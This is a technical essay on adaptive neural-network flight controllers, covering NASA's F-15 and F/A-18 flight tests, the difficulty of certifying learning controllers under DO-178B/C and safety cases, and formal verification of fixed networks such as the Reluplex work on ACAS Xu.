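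The weight on the pitch command generally reached its cap of −0.5 in these flights. A frozen stabilator halves the pitching force, and strengthening the command by half restores only half of the lost force. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher cap might have given better results.

Pilot B gave two ratings of 7, both for roll oscillations that began only after the network had adapted. The pilot's own corrections kept the oscillations going.

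The pilots also tried to keep a gun sight on another jet in a 3 g turn. With the surface frozen at trim, adaptation helped Pilot A bring the sight onto the target, improving the rating from 5 to 3. With the surface 2 degrees from trim, Pilot B's rating for keeping the sight on the target worsened from 2.5 to 6 in pitch and from 3 to 6 in roll.

### The weight that barely moved

To find the cause of the roll oscillations, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded at the end of each formation flight into a mathematical model of the aircraft, where they could change one weight at a time.

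On Pilot B's flight with the surface 2 degrees from trim, most of the trouble came from a weight of 0.33 that fed the roll command into the pitch network. The weight reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot moved the stick sideways, but it also distorted the roll response. Setting it to zero in the model made the roll response look normal again but brought back the unwanted pitching.

Changing the weight on the roll command in the roll network was a better remedy. This weight was −0.15 at the end of the flight. When Bosworth and Williams-Hayes set it to −0.5, its cap, the roll response returned to what they wanted, with no apparent drawback. A good set of weights therefore existed within the caps, but the network had not learned it.

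The roll weight adjusted a little when the surface froze but then hardly changed, because the dead zone stopped learning whenever the error was below a threshold. Formation flying mostly requires pitch corrections, so the roll errors stayed below that threshold even during the oscillation.

The dead zone worked as specified, but the specification mistakenly used the errors of a healthy aircraft to decide which errors to ignore in a damaged one. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues also found that the design's 23 weights had separate dead zones that did not match. In the roll network, one dead zone blocked almost all the errors while another let almost all of them through, so some weights adapted without the others that should have balanced them.

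Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommended smaller dead zones, but warned that the system must not become too sensitive.

### Pilots who adapted too

Pilot A twice flew the aircraft with the surface frozen at trim and no adaptation. The first time, Pilot A called it "real unpredictable in pitch" and gave a rating of 5 for holding position and 6 for returning to it. A fault in a control channel ended that flight before the network could be tried. On a later flight with the same failure, both ratings improved to 3 because the pilot had learned to fly the aircraft, which had not changed.

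The network improved the rating for holding position by two points compared with the first flight, but made no difference compared with the second. The pilots always flew each failure without adaptation first, which makes the comparison even less reliable. Any practice they gained would have made the network look better, but practice also improved the ratings without adaptation, leaving less room for the network to improve them.

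Recordings of stick movements showed that the pilots had learned, without realising it, to move the stick diagonally so that the sideways part cancelled the unwanted roll. This probably made learning harder for the network as well, because pitch and roll now changed together, leaving less information for separating their effects.

A standard formula for predicting pilot ratings from an aircraft's measured response gave 8.4 for the aircraft with the surface frozen at trim and no adaptation, but the pilots' actual ratings ranged from 3 to 6. Bomben and colleagues recommend using guest pilots who go straight to the largest failures. This would give a truer first impression and be closer to a real emergency, in which the pilot has had no practice with the damage.

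### Flights with reduced pitch stability

The project also tested a failure that affected both sides of the aircraft equally. The canards normally moved with the angle of attack to keep the aircraft stable. To simulate the failure, the engineers multiplied this movement by a factor they could set in flight. A factor of 1 left the movement unchanged, and a negative factor moved the canards in the wrong direction.

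The first flights went down to a factor of −0.5, which was milder than the simulator had predicted. With adaptation, Pilot A's formation ratings returned to those of the undamaged aircraft, while Pilot B's were mixed. The team then changed the software to allow larger failures. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured how close the aircraft came to instability.

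Engineers measure this with stability margins. The gain margin in these tests is how much weaker the control loop could become before the aircraft went unstable. The phase margin is how much further the response could lag behind the command, in degrees of a full cycle. With Bosworth's gain margins converted from decibels to percentages, the results were:

| Canard factor | Gain margin, no adaptation | Gain margin, adaptation | Phase margin, no adaptation | Phase margin, adaptation |
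|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% | 17° | 46° |

Adaptation made little difference to the margins in the mildest failure but a large difference in the most severe. The margins are better evidence for the learning controller than the formation ratings because they come from measurements and depend less on a pilot's opinion.

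However, such margins are defined for a controller that does not change. Bosworth calculated them by fixing each weight at its average value during the test manoeuvre, a choice he describes as somewhat arbitrary. The actual weights kept changing, and for the larger failures some never clearly settled, so the flights did not demonstrate the convergence that Jacklin and colleagues had asked for.

Without resetting the weights, Bosworth repeated a manoeuvre in which the pilot moves the stick back and forth faster and faster. The weight on the pitch command reached its cap. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but the stronger control loop had less stability margin at high frequencies and could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The learning rule reduces tracking error without accounting for stability margins, so it would respond only once oscillations had begun.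 Bosworth suggests measuring the margin in flight and including it in the rule, or relaxing the reference model when the damaged aircraft cannot match it safely.

### Removing the reason for the large dead zones

By 2009 the team had flown a redesigned controller. Burken and colleagues explain that the large dead zones had compensated for an underlying fault. In both the pitch and roll networks, one input included the conventional controller's correction, which was calculated from the same error that drove the learning. In the learning rule, B therefore tended to have the same sign as U, and the product UB behaved much like U². Since a square is never negative, the weight tended to grow in one direction whatever the cause of the error.

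Delays made this worse. Signals between the network and the flight computer took four or five time steps, or about 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, so the aircraft always lagged slightly behind the reference model during a manoeuvre. Learning could not remove that error, but the weight kept growing anyway. The controller became too strong, and the resulting oscillations produced more error to learn from. The dead zones and caps limited this effect, but they also blocked useful learning.

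The redesign took the conventional controller's correction out of the inputs. It also replaced the separate dead zones with one for each axis, which for roll ignored errors below 2 degrees per second. The weights now decayed slightly at every step, so those that did not help to reduce the error would fade. Finally, the network learned more slowly during violent manoeuvres. For a single input, the reduced gain is

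Ĝ = G/(1 + RB²)

where R is a constant chosen by the designer. With R = 1, an input of 3 cuts the speed of learning to a tenth.

With the left stabilator frozen at trim, the average rating for holding formation was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original network and 3 with the redesigned network. In rolls from one bank angle to another, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees per second without adaptation to 7 with the redesigned network. The improvement is plausible because the redesign corrected a known fault, but Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data. They had also redesigned the controller after studying this type of failure, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle failures they had not seen.

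The new controller still did some unwanted learning. When Larson and colleagues checked it in a simulator with a healthy aircraft, four of the yaw weights grew throughout each test, but they stayed small and the controller passed.

Bomben and colleagues had already reported that the original system needed a lot of tuning, often by trial in the piloted simulator. They wrote that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

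### Simpler controllers on an F/A-18

In its next project, NASA looked for adaptive controllers that would be easier to verify. In 2011 it tested three on a modified F/A-18 fighter, as Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues describe in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*. The simplest had essentially one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll. The second used the same numbers but added damping and slowed its learning during large motions. The most complex also had another number in each axis to counter outside disturbances.

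The engineers required the controllers to "do no harm", meaning they should not noticeably worsen the handling of a healthy aircraft. The simplest controller met this requirement, but the most complex one failed because its extra parameter changed the aircraft's response while the pilot was manoeuvring, which made the aircraft less predictable. One pilot rated that controller 5 for bringing a target into the sight.

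The engineers then simulated two failures. One removed 80% of the aircraft's natural resistance to pitching, and the other reversed its resistance to rolling, so that the aircraft slightly amplified its own roll. All three controllers reduced the tracking error after both failures. They also improved the ratings for getting into position, but the results for precise tracking were less clear.

The controller with added damping caused a severe roll oscillation. At first, the value it used to cancel the roll failure was correct. The test aircraft then flew too close behind the other jet, whose wingtip vortex pushed it steadily to one side. The controller responded as if the aircraft itself had changed, and adjusted the value to compensate. Within a few seconds, the value was as large as the correct one but had the opposite sign, which doubled the effect of the failure. The pilot repeated the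 task, and the published rating for that controller comes from the second attempt.

In simulation, the simplest controller sometimes adapted too much and became unstable, so the engineers added the damping and the slower learning. In flight, however, the simplest controller had no significant side effects, while the modified one oscillated in a situation created by another aircraft's wake. Hanson and colleagues propose filtering out steady errors before they reach the roll controller, a method that had already worked for pitch.

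NASA reports ten research flights in the 2011 series and concludes that the simpler controllers gave improvements similar to those of the F-15 design. A later F/A-18 experiment also addressed structural loads. It used strain sensors to measure the loads and limit them directly, so it did not need a loads model like the one that had been too large for the F-15's computer.

In 2013, NASA used the same F/A-18 as a stand-in for its large Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, and completed six flight tests of an adaptive controller for the rocket. The controller raises or lowers the overall strength of the rocket's attitude control. *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* describes it as part of the rocket's baseline autopilot design.

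## Trying to certify flight controllers that learn: DO-178B and the safety case

NASA flew its learning controllers on research aircraft, with test pilots who knew which failure was coming. To put one in an airliner, a manufacturer would have to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and by 2008 nobody had done so. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, compared DO-178B's contents with what developers of such a controller could realistically supply. He left out gain scheduling, which regulators already accepted because engineers can test each stored set of controller settings in advance.

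### Six harder items out of 25

DO-178B contains no special provisions for adaptive software. It was only guidance, but the industry treated it as a set of requirements because the FAA had not defined any other way to show compliance.

Jacklin condensed the guidance into 25 items and judged whether each was harder to satisfy for an adaptive controller than for a conventional one. For 19 of them, including source code, coding standards and problem reports, he saw no special difficulty. He marked these six as harder:

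- the performance requirements
- the software requirements, including those that developers derive along the way
- the verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
- the plan for software aspects of certification, in which the applicant explains how it will satisfy the regulator
- the life-cycle data, meaning the records of how the software was developed

The count depends on how Jacklin grouped the items, so it does not mean that three-quarters of the problem was solved. The first four items determine whether anyone can tell a good controller from a bad one, and the other two are hard partly because those four are hard.

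The way engineers develop these controllers also leaves gaps in the life-cycle data. They try a learning gain in a simulator, change it when something goes wrong, and stop when the controller works, usually without recording the failed attempts. DO-178B, however, calls for developers to define the tests before they write the code.

The verification plan has to cover the convergence, speed and stability of the learning, and simulation can show these only for the cases that engineers run. Ten uncertain quantities with five test values each give almost ten million combinations, which would take more than 18 years at a minute per run. RASCLE, a tool at NASA's Langley Research Center, reduced the number of runs by changing the quantities in whichever direction reduced the aircraft's stability fastest. This kind of search is good at finding a weakness, but it can miss others elsewhere.

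Lyapunov proofs cover infinitely many cases, but Jacklin doubted that they would ever provide enough assurance for certification. Besides the limits described earlier, he argued that most engineers find the proofs hard to follow, and that an official who cannot follow a proof may give it little weight.

Redundancy is also harder to use with learning controllers. DO-178B recommends protecting critical functions with two programs that calculate the same answer by different methods, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. But two learning controllers might both bring the aircraft back to level flight while moving the controls differently on the way, so a disagreement between them would not show that either was faulty.

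### Writing a requirement for unforeseen damage

A requirement for an intact aircraft might read: "When the pilot commands a roll rate of 10 degrees per second, the aircraft reaches 9 within one second and never exceeds 12." A tester can give the command at many speeds and altitudes and mark each run pass or fail.

The obvious requirement is that the controller must keep a damaged aircraft controllable, but to test this, the tester has to choose the damage. A specific failure, such as a tail surface frozen 4 degrees from its normal position, can be tested, but designers could also prepare settings for it in advance and do without learning. Testing for "any damage" would never end. Setting the pass mark is just as difficult, because an aircraft that has lost most of an aileron may be physically unable to roll at 9 degrees per second, so a failed test may be no evidence of a software fault.

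In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, tried to specify what damage an adaptive controller would have to handle. He considered damage to "any part of any one flight surface", but the controller's task would depend on whether the part had come off cleanly or was still flapping. He also considered the failure of any one actuator, the device that moves a control surface, but thought manufacturers would do better to build in more fault tolerance. He concluded that a useful damage assumption was almost impossible to write, and that engineers might as well certify the controller for an undamaged aircraft.

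Jacklin suggested giving the adaptive controller a narrower role, as a tool that the pilot chooses to use. He pointed to an autopilot that Cirrus had introduced in its light aircraft, with a button that levels the wings from as much as 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. The regulator had approved the button as part of the autopilot, which the pilot also chooses to use. An adaptive controller in this role might similarly qualify for a less demanding safety category. The Cirrus device did not learn, however, so it is a precedent only for how to classify such a controller.

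### Deterministic software that behaves differently each time

Some developers thought that adaptive software needed no new methods. Jacklin cites a 2005 talk by Santhanam, a Boeing engineer, for the view that existing methods can satisfy every DO-178B guideline. Part of Santhanam's argument was that adaptive software is deterministic given the same inputs and starting state.

The one-parameter roll controller from the earlier stability proof can respond differently to identical gusts, depending on what it has already learned. With a = 2, k = 1 and γ = 1 as before, a gust that starts the aircraft rolling at 1 degree per second takes the estimate of a from zero to 2.41, and the roll rate grows for a while before it dies away. When an identical gust arrives a minute later, the roll rate falls immediately, and the estimate settles at 2.73. If the pilot then restarts the controller, the estimate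 returns to zero, and a third identical gust produces the first response again.

The software followed its code exactly each time. Engineers who record the inputs and the starting estimate can replay any of these responses, so they can investigate an accident. Santhanam's point therefore answers the complaint that learning software is inherently unrepeatable.

Testers of a learning controller still have to choose which starting states to try. A test that begins with an estimate of zero is little evidence of how the controller will behave on a flight that begins at 2.73. A neural network may have dozens of weights instead of one estimate, and no one can list in advance the inputs that will shape them. Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, attributed the unpredictability to the environment, since most controllers are deterministic but learn from conditions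 that are not.

In 2008 Jacklin accepted that developers could write all the documents that DO-178B called for. But the guidance gave no measure of whether a plan for testing an adaptive controller was good enough. The FAA and the engineer it designated for the project had to decide, and they had no earlier approval to compare it with. The problem was partly circular, since there would be no precedent until someone obtained an approval, but an applicant could not solve it by pointing out that the code was deterministic.

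### Arguing for safety instead of correctness

Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems*, traced the difficulty to the purpose of DO-178B. Engineers first analyse the safety of a description of the system, then use DO-178B to ensure that the software matches the description and does nothing else. In his words, "DO-178B is about correctness, not safety". This works for conventional software, because a program that matches a safe description adds no new hazards. But the designers of an adaptive controller deliberately leave some of its behaviour to be settled in flight, so the software has no complete description to match.

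Rushby proposed examining the finished software for safety directly, using a safety case that independent assessors would judge. A safety case makes its argument explicit, whereas standards usually specify only the evidence. He gave the example of MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in DO-178B, where it is unclear whether high coverage is meant as evidence of good testing or of good requirements.

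Existing practice allowed for this. Regulators approve software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, and according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the applicant proposes how to show compliance.

For a controller that adapts all the time, the best evidence would be a proof that the aircraft is safe whatever values the controller learns. Suppose a network can add at most 2 degrees to any control-surface command, and engineers have proved the conventional controller can cope with any such addition. A badly trained network would then make the aircraft fly less well, but not dangerously. Rushby's colleague Ashish Tiwari worked toward a proof of this kind in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (2010), which formally verified one type of adaptive controller. The method was to write templates for the assumptions and guarantees, then use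 an algebra program to solve the resulting formula. Like the Lyapunov proofs, the result applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft.

### Deciding when to switch

A controller that adapts only when the aircraft would otherwise crash might be easier to certify, since it has little to make worse. But then something has to determine when to switch it on. Rushby illustrated the danger of getting this wrong with American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went out of control in May 1997. As the pilots tried to recover, the aircraft's fault-detection system registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second. The reading was correct, but the system treated it as implausible and reset the flight displays, so the pilots lost their instruments when they most needed them.

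Rushby's formula for the risk of a monitored system includes this term for switching by mistake:

(1 − f) × c × P

Here f is the share of flights that need the adaptive mode, c is the harm from entering it unnecessarily, and P is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that will trigger the mode wrongly. Almost no flights need the adaptive mode, so 1 − f is close to 1. If one mistaken switch in a hundred caused a crash, P would have to be below one in ten million to keep this risk under one crash in a billion flights, and ordinary testing could not demonstrate that. Rushby hoped that a monitor simple enough to prove correct might justify such confidence, but he thought its most likely flaw was that it would correctly monitor the wrong thing.

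Software requirements are a poor choice of what to monitor, because a program can satisfy all of them while the system as a whole is failing. In February 2005, for example, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because certain tanks had run critically low on fuel. Both of the aircraft's fuel-control computers had faults. The healthier one was supposed to send the commands, but the system picked one that could not send any. The backups did not take over because the computers had not both reported failure.

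Rushby recommended monitoring the assumptions of the safety case instead. If engineers have proved that the system S meets the claims C provided that the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, they have

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ C

where ⊢ means "is enough to prove". A monitor that detects a false assumption knows that the proof no longer applies, even if no requirement has yet failed. On the A340, the relevant assumption would have been that the chosen computer could send commands. Some assumptions have no sensor to check them, though, including many about which faults can occur.

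In his later talk, Rushby was more sceptical about using adaptive control in emergencies. He thought that automatic switching to an adaptive mode would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual switch. He preferred Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, in which an adaptive controller flies the aircraft within limits guarded by a simple certified controller. A monitor tracks a Lyapunov function, and the certified controller takes over if the function's value reaches a set limit.

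Simplex could save manufacturers money on a healthy aircraft. They may need as many as 30 sets of gains for different flight conditions, and have to certify each one. With Simplex, they could instead certify a few crude but safe controllers and leave the fine adjustment to the adaptive one. On a badly damaged aircraft, however, the certified controller may no longer be safe, so someone would have to remove the protection, which would bring back the problem of switching. The design is therefore harder to approve for damaged aircraft, even though learning might save them.

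Rushby was not much troubled by this, because he doubted that the risk of damage justified adaptive control. Its supporters often cited the DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City after losing its hydraulics and the Boeing 737 that crashed near Pittsburgh after its rudder jammed at full deflection. He thought both aircraft should have been designed better instead. His argument is convincing for known weaknesses such as these, but manufacturers cannot redesign an aircraft to remove a weakness that nobody has noticed.

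### The York safety arguments

A group at the University of York had worked on what the argument itself should contain. Kurd and Kelly, whose doubts about testing neural networks came up earlier, had proposed four criteria for a network in a safety-critical role:

1. It has learned the intended relationship between inputs and outputs.
2. Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable.
3. It tolerates faults in its inputs.
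4. It does not produce hazardous outputs.

A low average error on test examples partly supports the first criterion but none of the others. The second is the hardest to support for a network that learns in service. The fourth can be easier to support than it looks, because engineers can limit a network's output without understanding its weights.

Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007), in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, applied this approach to adaptive flight control for the US military. They compared the fixed program that runs a neural network to an interpreter, and what the network has learned to the rules the interpreter executes. A developer could show that the interpreter meets DO-178B at Level A and still not know what the aircraft will do, which they described as verifying the implementation without validating the behaviour.

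They divided an aircraft's behaviour into normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. Adaptation is valuable if it makes the aircraft safe in some situations where a conventional controller would lose it. One form of their argument therefore makes four claims:

| Claim about the adaptive controller | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| It matches a conventional controller in normal flight | Running both on the same inputs |
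| It matches a conventional controller in abnormal but safe flight | Running both on the same inputs |
| It is safe in some situations where a conventional controller is not | Simulated damage |
| Its response to damage adds no risk to the first two situations | Analysis of the design, such as proof that the response cannot start by mistake |

The F-15's network would not have satisfied the second claim, since it caused roll oscillations in an aircraft that the pilots could already fly with a frozen tail surface. The third claim again depends on which damage is simulated. Alexander and colleagues hoped that assessors would accept a credible and challenging selection, and they asked NASA for guidance on how to choose it.

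Another form of the argument uses a test from British safety law, which requires developers to reduce risks to as low as is reasonably practicable. The developer would have to show that no conventional method could provide the same benefit, that the remaining risk was tolerable, and that reducing it further would cost more than it was worth.

The group's most promising idea for a network that learns in flight was to guarantee limits on its behaviour rather than its exact behaviour. Kurd, Kelly and a colleague had done this with an unusual type of network. Choosing what to limit is difficult, because a tight limit on each control surface could prevent the large movements that a damaged aircraft needs. Alexander and colleagues therefore preferred to limit the motion of the whole aircraft, but admitted that they lacked the expertise to judge whether a monitor could do this.

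Safety engineers normally extract such argument patterns from safety cases that have succeeded. No safety case for an adaptive flight controller existed, so the group worked from first principles and said it did not expect every pattern to survive.

### When the argument is persuasive and wrong

The main objection to safety cases is that a well-written one can convince its readers of something false. A real case is long, the applicant who writes it wants approval, and an assessor may not notice a missing step. Rushby took this objection seriously, citing John Knight of the University of Virginia, who had examined several example cases and found them flawed. He also acknowledged that a prescriptive process like DO-178B at least sets a minimum. Tools at the time could diagram an argument but could not check whether its conclusion followed.

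His reply was to let a computer check the logic. Engineers would write a very abstract model of the system and state their assumptions as axioms. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and mathematical conditions can all be true together, would then look for a case in which the assumptions held and the claim failed. Rushby tried this on a self-checking pair, two identical computers that compare their outputs and report a fault if they differ. The solver kept producing counterexamples until he had supplied three assumptions:

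- If both computers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If the computers receive different inputs, their outputs differ.
- If the computers receive the same input, it is the correct one.

An ordinary written argument could easily have left out these assumptions. The first is especially doubtful, because two identical computers may well make the same mistake. Rushby had to state that assumption to use the solver, but the solver could not check whether it was true. His method therefore deals with faulty reasoning, but people must still judge whether the premises are true. He had not yet tried it on a system that adapts.

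Jacklin had a similar worry. He described a safety case as an argument that the developers have followed every best practice, and pointed out that this may not prove the system is safe. But he added that software that satisfies DO-178B might also be unsafe.

As Rushby observed, standards work well in conservative fields because they incorporate the lessons of earlier systems. DO-178B had that advantage for conventional flight software, but it had no such record for controllers that learn. An applicant therefore gave up less by choosing a safety case over the standard for a learning controller than for conventional software.

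### Margins calculated before the flight

Whichever form the argument takes, it needs evidence about how close the controller comes to instability. The usual gain and phase margins do not suit a controller whose gains keep changing, and a higher learning gain still makes the controller adapt faster at the expense of stability.

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by Honeywell and NASA for the FAA, describes L1 adaptive control. The controller estimates the effect of damage to the aircraft as fast as its computer allows, but a filter limits how quickly it acts on the estimate. The filter determines the stability margins, and the designer chooses it before the flight.

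The rolling aircraft provides a simplified example. Let d be the effect of the damage, so that d = ax and

dx/dt = d + u

The controller can estimate d by measuring how fast the roll rate is changing and subtracting its own command u. If d̂ is this estimate, the command is

u = −kx − v

dv/dt = ω(d̂ − v)

The correction v lags behind the estimate, and a larger ω shortens the lag. If the estimate is practically instantaneous and the controls respond without delay, the roll dies away whenever a is less than k + ω. With k = 1, the controller can handle any a below 11 when ω = 10, and any a below 101 when ω = 100.

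The higher value makes the controller less tolerant of delay. For damage of a = 2, the first controller stays stable if the controls respond up to about 0.12 seconds late, but the second tolerates only about 0.015 seconds. Signals on the F-15 took 0.05 to 0.06 seconds to pass between the network and the flight computer. Engineers could calculate that a delay of that length would make the second controller unstable.

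The example also shows why the margins are so well defined. Putting d̂ = dx/dt − u into the equation for v and starting from rest gives

u = −(k + ω)x − kω∫x dt

The unknown a has disappeared, leaving a conventional controller with fixed gains. Real L1 designs estimate at a finite speed and deal with more complicated aircraft, so they do not reduce exactly to a fixed-gain controller. But the closer a design comes to one, the easier it is to certify and the less it depends on learning.

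Wilkinson and colleagues write that L1 control adapts quickly with guaranteed stability. The guarantee applies only within stated limits. Engineers must still specify the worst damage the aircraft might suffer, the assumption Rushby found so hard to write, and the remaining control surfaces must be strong enough to carry out the commands.

### The studies of 2015 and 2016

NASA also commissioned a wider survey from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) grouped by approach the adaptive and artificial intelligence algorithms proposed for civil aviation, and identified the obstacles to certifying each. They saw serious barriers, because certification is based on the idea that engineers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it enters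 service.

Wilkinson and colleagues likewise found that they could say little about adaptive systems in general, so they worked through DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, for one example controller. Taking a position between Jacklin's and Rushby's, they concluded that developers should first build a safety case for the whole system, then derive precise requirements from it, and only then apply DO-178C to the software. The requirements would state when the controller may adapt, the allowed range for each learned value, and what happens if a value leaves it. A tester can check all of these without knowing what damage the aircraft will suffer.

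This removed much of the difficulty that Jacklin described, but two gaps remained. A learned value can be any number within its range, so testers need a way to divide the possible values into a manageable number of groups, where the values in each group lead to similar behavior. They also need to measure how much of the learned range they have covered, as structural coverage does for code. Wilkinson and colleagues knew of no technique for either.

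Some of their proposed safeguards also had known weaknesses. They suggested that a controller ignore small inputs so that it would not learn from sensor noise, but NASA's F-15 had already shown that such dead zones can block learning that the aircraft needs.

Their example of a neural fuel gauge shows how much simpler the task becomes when the network does not learn in service. Its developers trained the network on a detailed model of the tank, froze it, and checked it against separate data. They then showed mathematically that its readings could not vary wildly between the test points.

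In 2018, NASA's Nhan Nguyen still listed certification gaps among the problems of adaptive flight control, in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

DO-178C remains the usual basis for approving airborne software. It came with supplements on formal methods and model-based development that let developers replace some testing with proof and analysis. It has no guidance on judging training data or a learned function, and regulators have been preparing separate material.

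In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes its May 2023 roadmap, which sorts AI applications by the role of the human. At Level 1, the system assists a person. At Level 2, it makes some decisions or acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may work with little or no human intervention. EASA's March 2024 guidance covered Levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act.

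According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the 2025 proposal covers systems trained by supervised or unsupervised learning, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a further draft of its guidance, adding Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers can do that learning in a simulator and freeze the result, so including the technique does not by itself allow an aircraft to learn in flight.

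The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety favours starting with "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, rather than "learning" systems, which keep changing. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have jointly drafted a development standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that also concentrates on models trained before use.

Neither regulator appears to have approved a civil flight controller that learns in flight. Jacklin reported in 2008 that the FAA had certified none, and Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in 2016 that civil aviation did not use adaptive systems. The current proposals give manufacturers a clearer route to approval for a fixed network, if they can show how it will behave across its whole input range.

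## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: proving properties of a fixed neural network

The weights of a fixed network no longer change, so a program can try to prove what the network will output over a whole range of inputs, including untested ones. In 2010 researchers did this for a network with three hidden neurons, which are those between the inputs and the outputs. By 2017 others had done it for networks with 300 hidden neurons, meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding, though one proof took two days.

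### Three neurons and a robot arm

In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella studied a network that estimated the position of the end of a robot arm from the angles of its six joints. According to a blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), the network had three hidden neurons and learned from 141 examples, apparently in 0.64 seconds. Even if every example lies inside the arm's safe region, a network may output a position outside it for some other set of angles. Pulina and Tacchella proved that their network would not do this for any set of angles.

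Their neurons used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve given by σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is awkward for a solver. They replaced the curve with a row of boxes that enclosed it and treated every point in a box as a possible output. Suppose a neuron receives 0.4, which gives a true output of 0.60. If the box covers inputs from 0 to 1, the solver treats any output from 0.50 to 0.73 as possible. If outputs above 0.7 are unsafe, it will report a violation that the real network cannot produce. Halving the width of the boxes lowers the highest possible output to 0.62, which removes the false alarm.

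The program started with wide boxes and searched for an unsafe output. If it found none, the real network was safe too, because the boxes contained the whole curve. If it found one, it ran the real network on the same input. If that output was also unsafe, the violation was real. Otherwise the boxes were too coarse, so the program narrowed them and searched again. Pulina and Tacchella also added the false alarms to the training data, which brought the network's outputs closer to the safe range.

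The blog post points out that an engineer could have clipped the outputs to keep them in range, as the F-15 software did, and could have calculated the arm's position exactly from its geometry. The proof was therefore useful mainly as a demonstration. Pulina and Tacchella's later work handled networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (2022) continued this research with a successor to the solver they had used.

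### A two-gigabyte table in three megabytes

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. ACAS Xu belongs to a newer family of such systems and tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn. Its developers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with neural networks.

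The table has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The developers used nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

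Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 hidden neurons in six layers, with about 13,000 weights. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this was not enough for the networks, because a network also gives an output for every point between the tested ones, and any of those outputs might be wrong. The group, at Stanford University, developed a solver that could rule out such errors across a whole region of inputs.

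### Splitting only when necessary

The ACAS Xu networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, instead of a sigmoid:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the sign of its input is fixed, a solver can treat the ReLU as a straight line. But the sign may change with the network's input, and 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to work through.

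A network with two ReLUs shows why the signs matter. For x between −1 and 1, let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

and suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. Interval arithmetic, which carries an upper and a lower limit through each operation, puts both ReLUs between 0 and 1, and therefore puts y between 0 and 2. This limit is too loose, because it allows both ReLUs to reach 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1. Splitting on the sign of x removes the problem. If x is positive or zero, then y = x, and if x is negative, then y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds.

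Reluplex also splits, but tries to avoid it. It looks for a violation, here an x for which y is 1.5 or more. It gives each ReLU two variables, b for the value going in and f for the value coming out. The rest of the problem then consists of linear constraints: b₁ = x, b₂ = −x, y = f₁ + f₂, and the limits on x and y. The simplex algorithm, a standard method with no connection to Sha's Simplex architecture, can solve constraints of this kind quickly. The search might go as follows:

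1. Ignoring the ReLUs, the solver finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, such as x = 0, f₁ = 1.5 and f₂ = 0.
2. The first ReLU is now wrong, because f₁ should be ReLU(0) = 0. The solver tries to repair it by raising x to 1.5, but x cannot exceed 1. Other repairs break other constraints.
3. After five attempts to repair the same ReLU, the solver splits on its sign. It finds no solution in either case, so no violation exists and the property is proved.

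When a violation exists, the solver may find it without splitting. Katz and colleagues worked through the same small network by hand, looking for an x between 0 and 1 that gives y between 0.5 and 1. They reached x = 0.5 after a few repairs.

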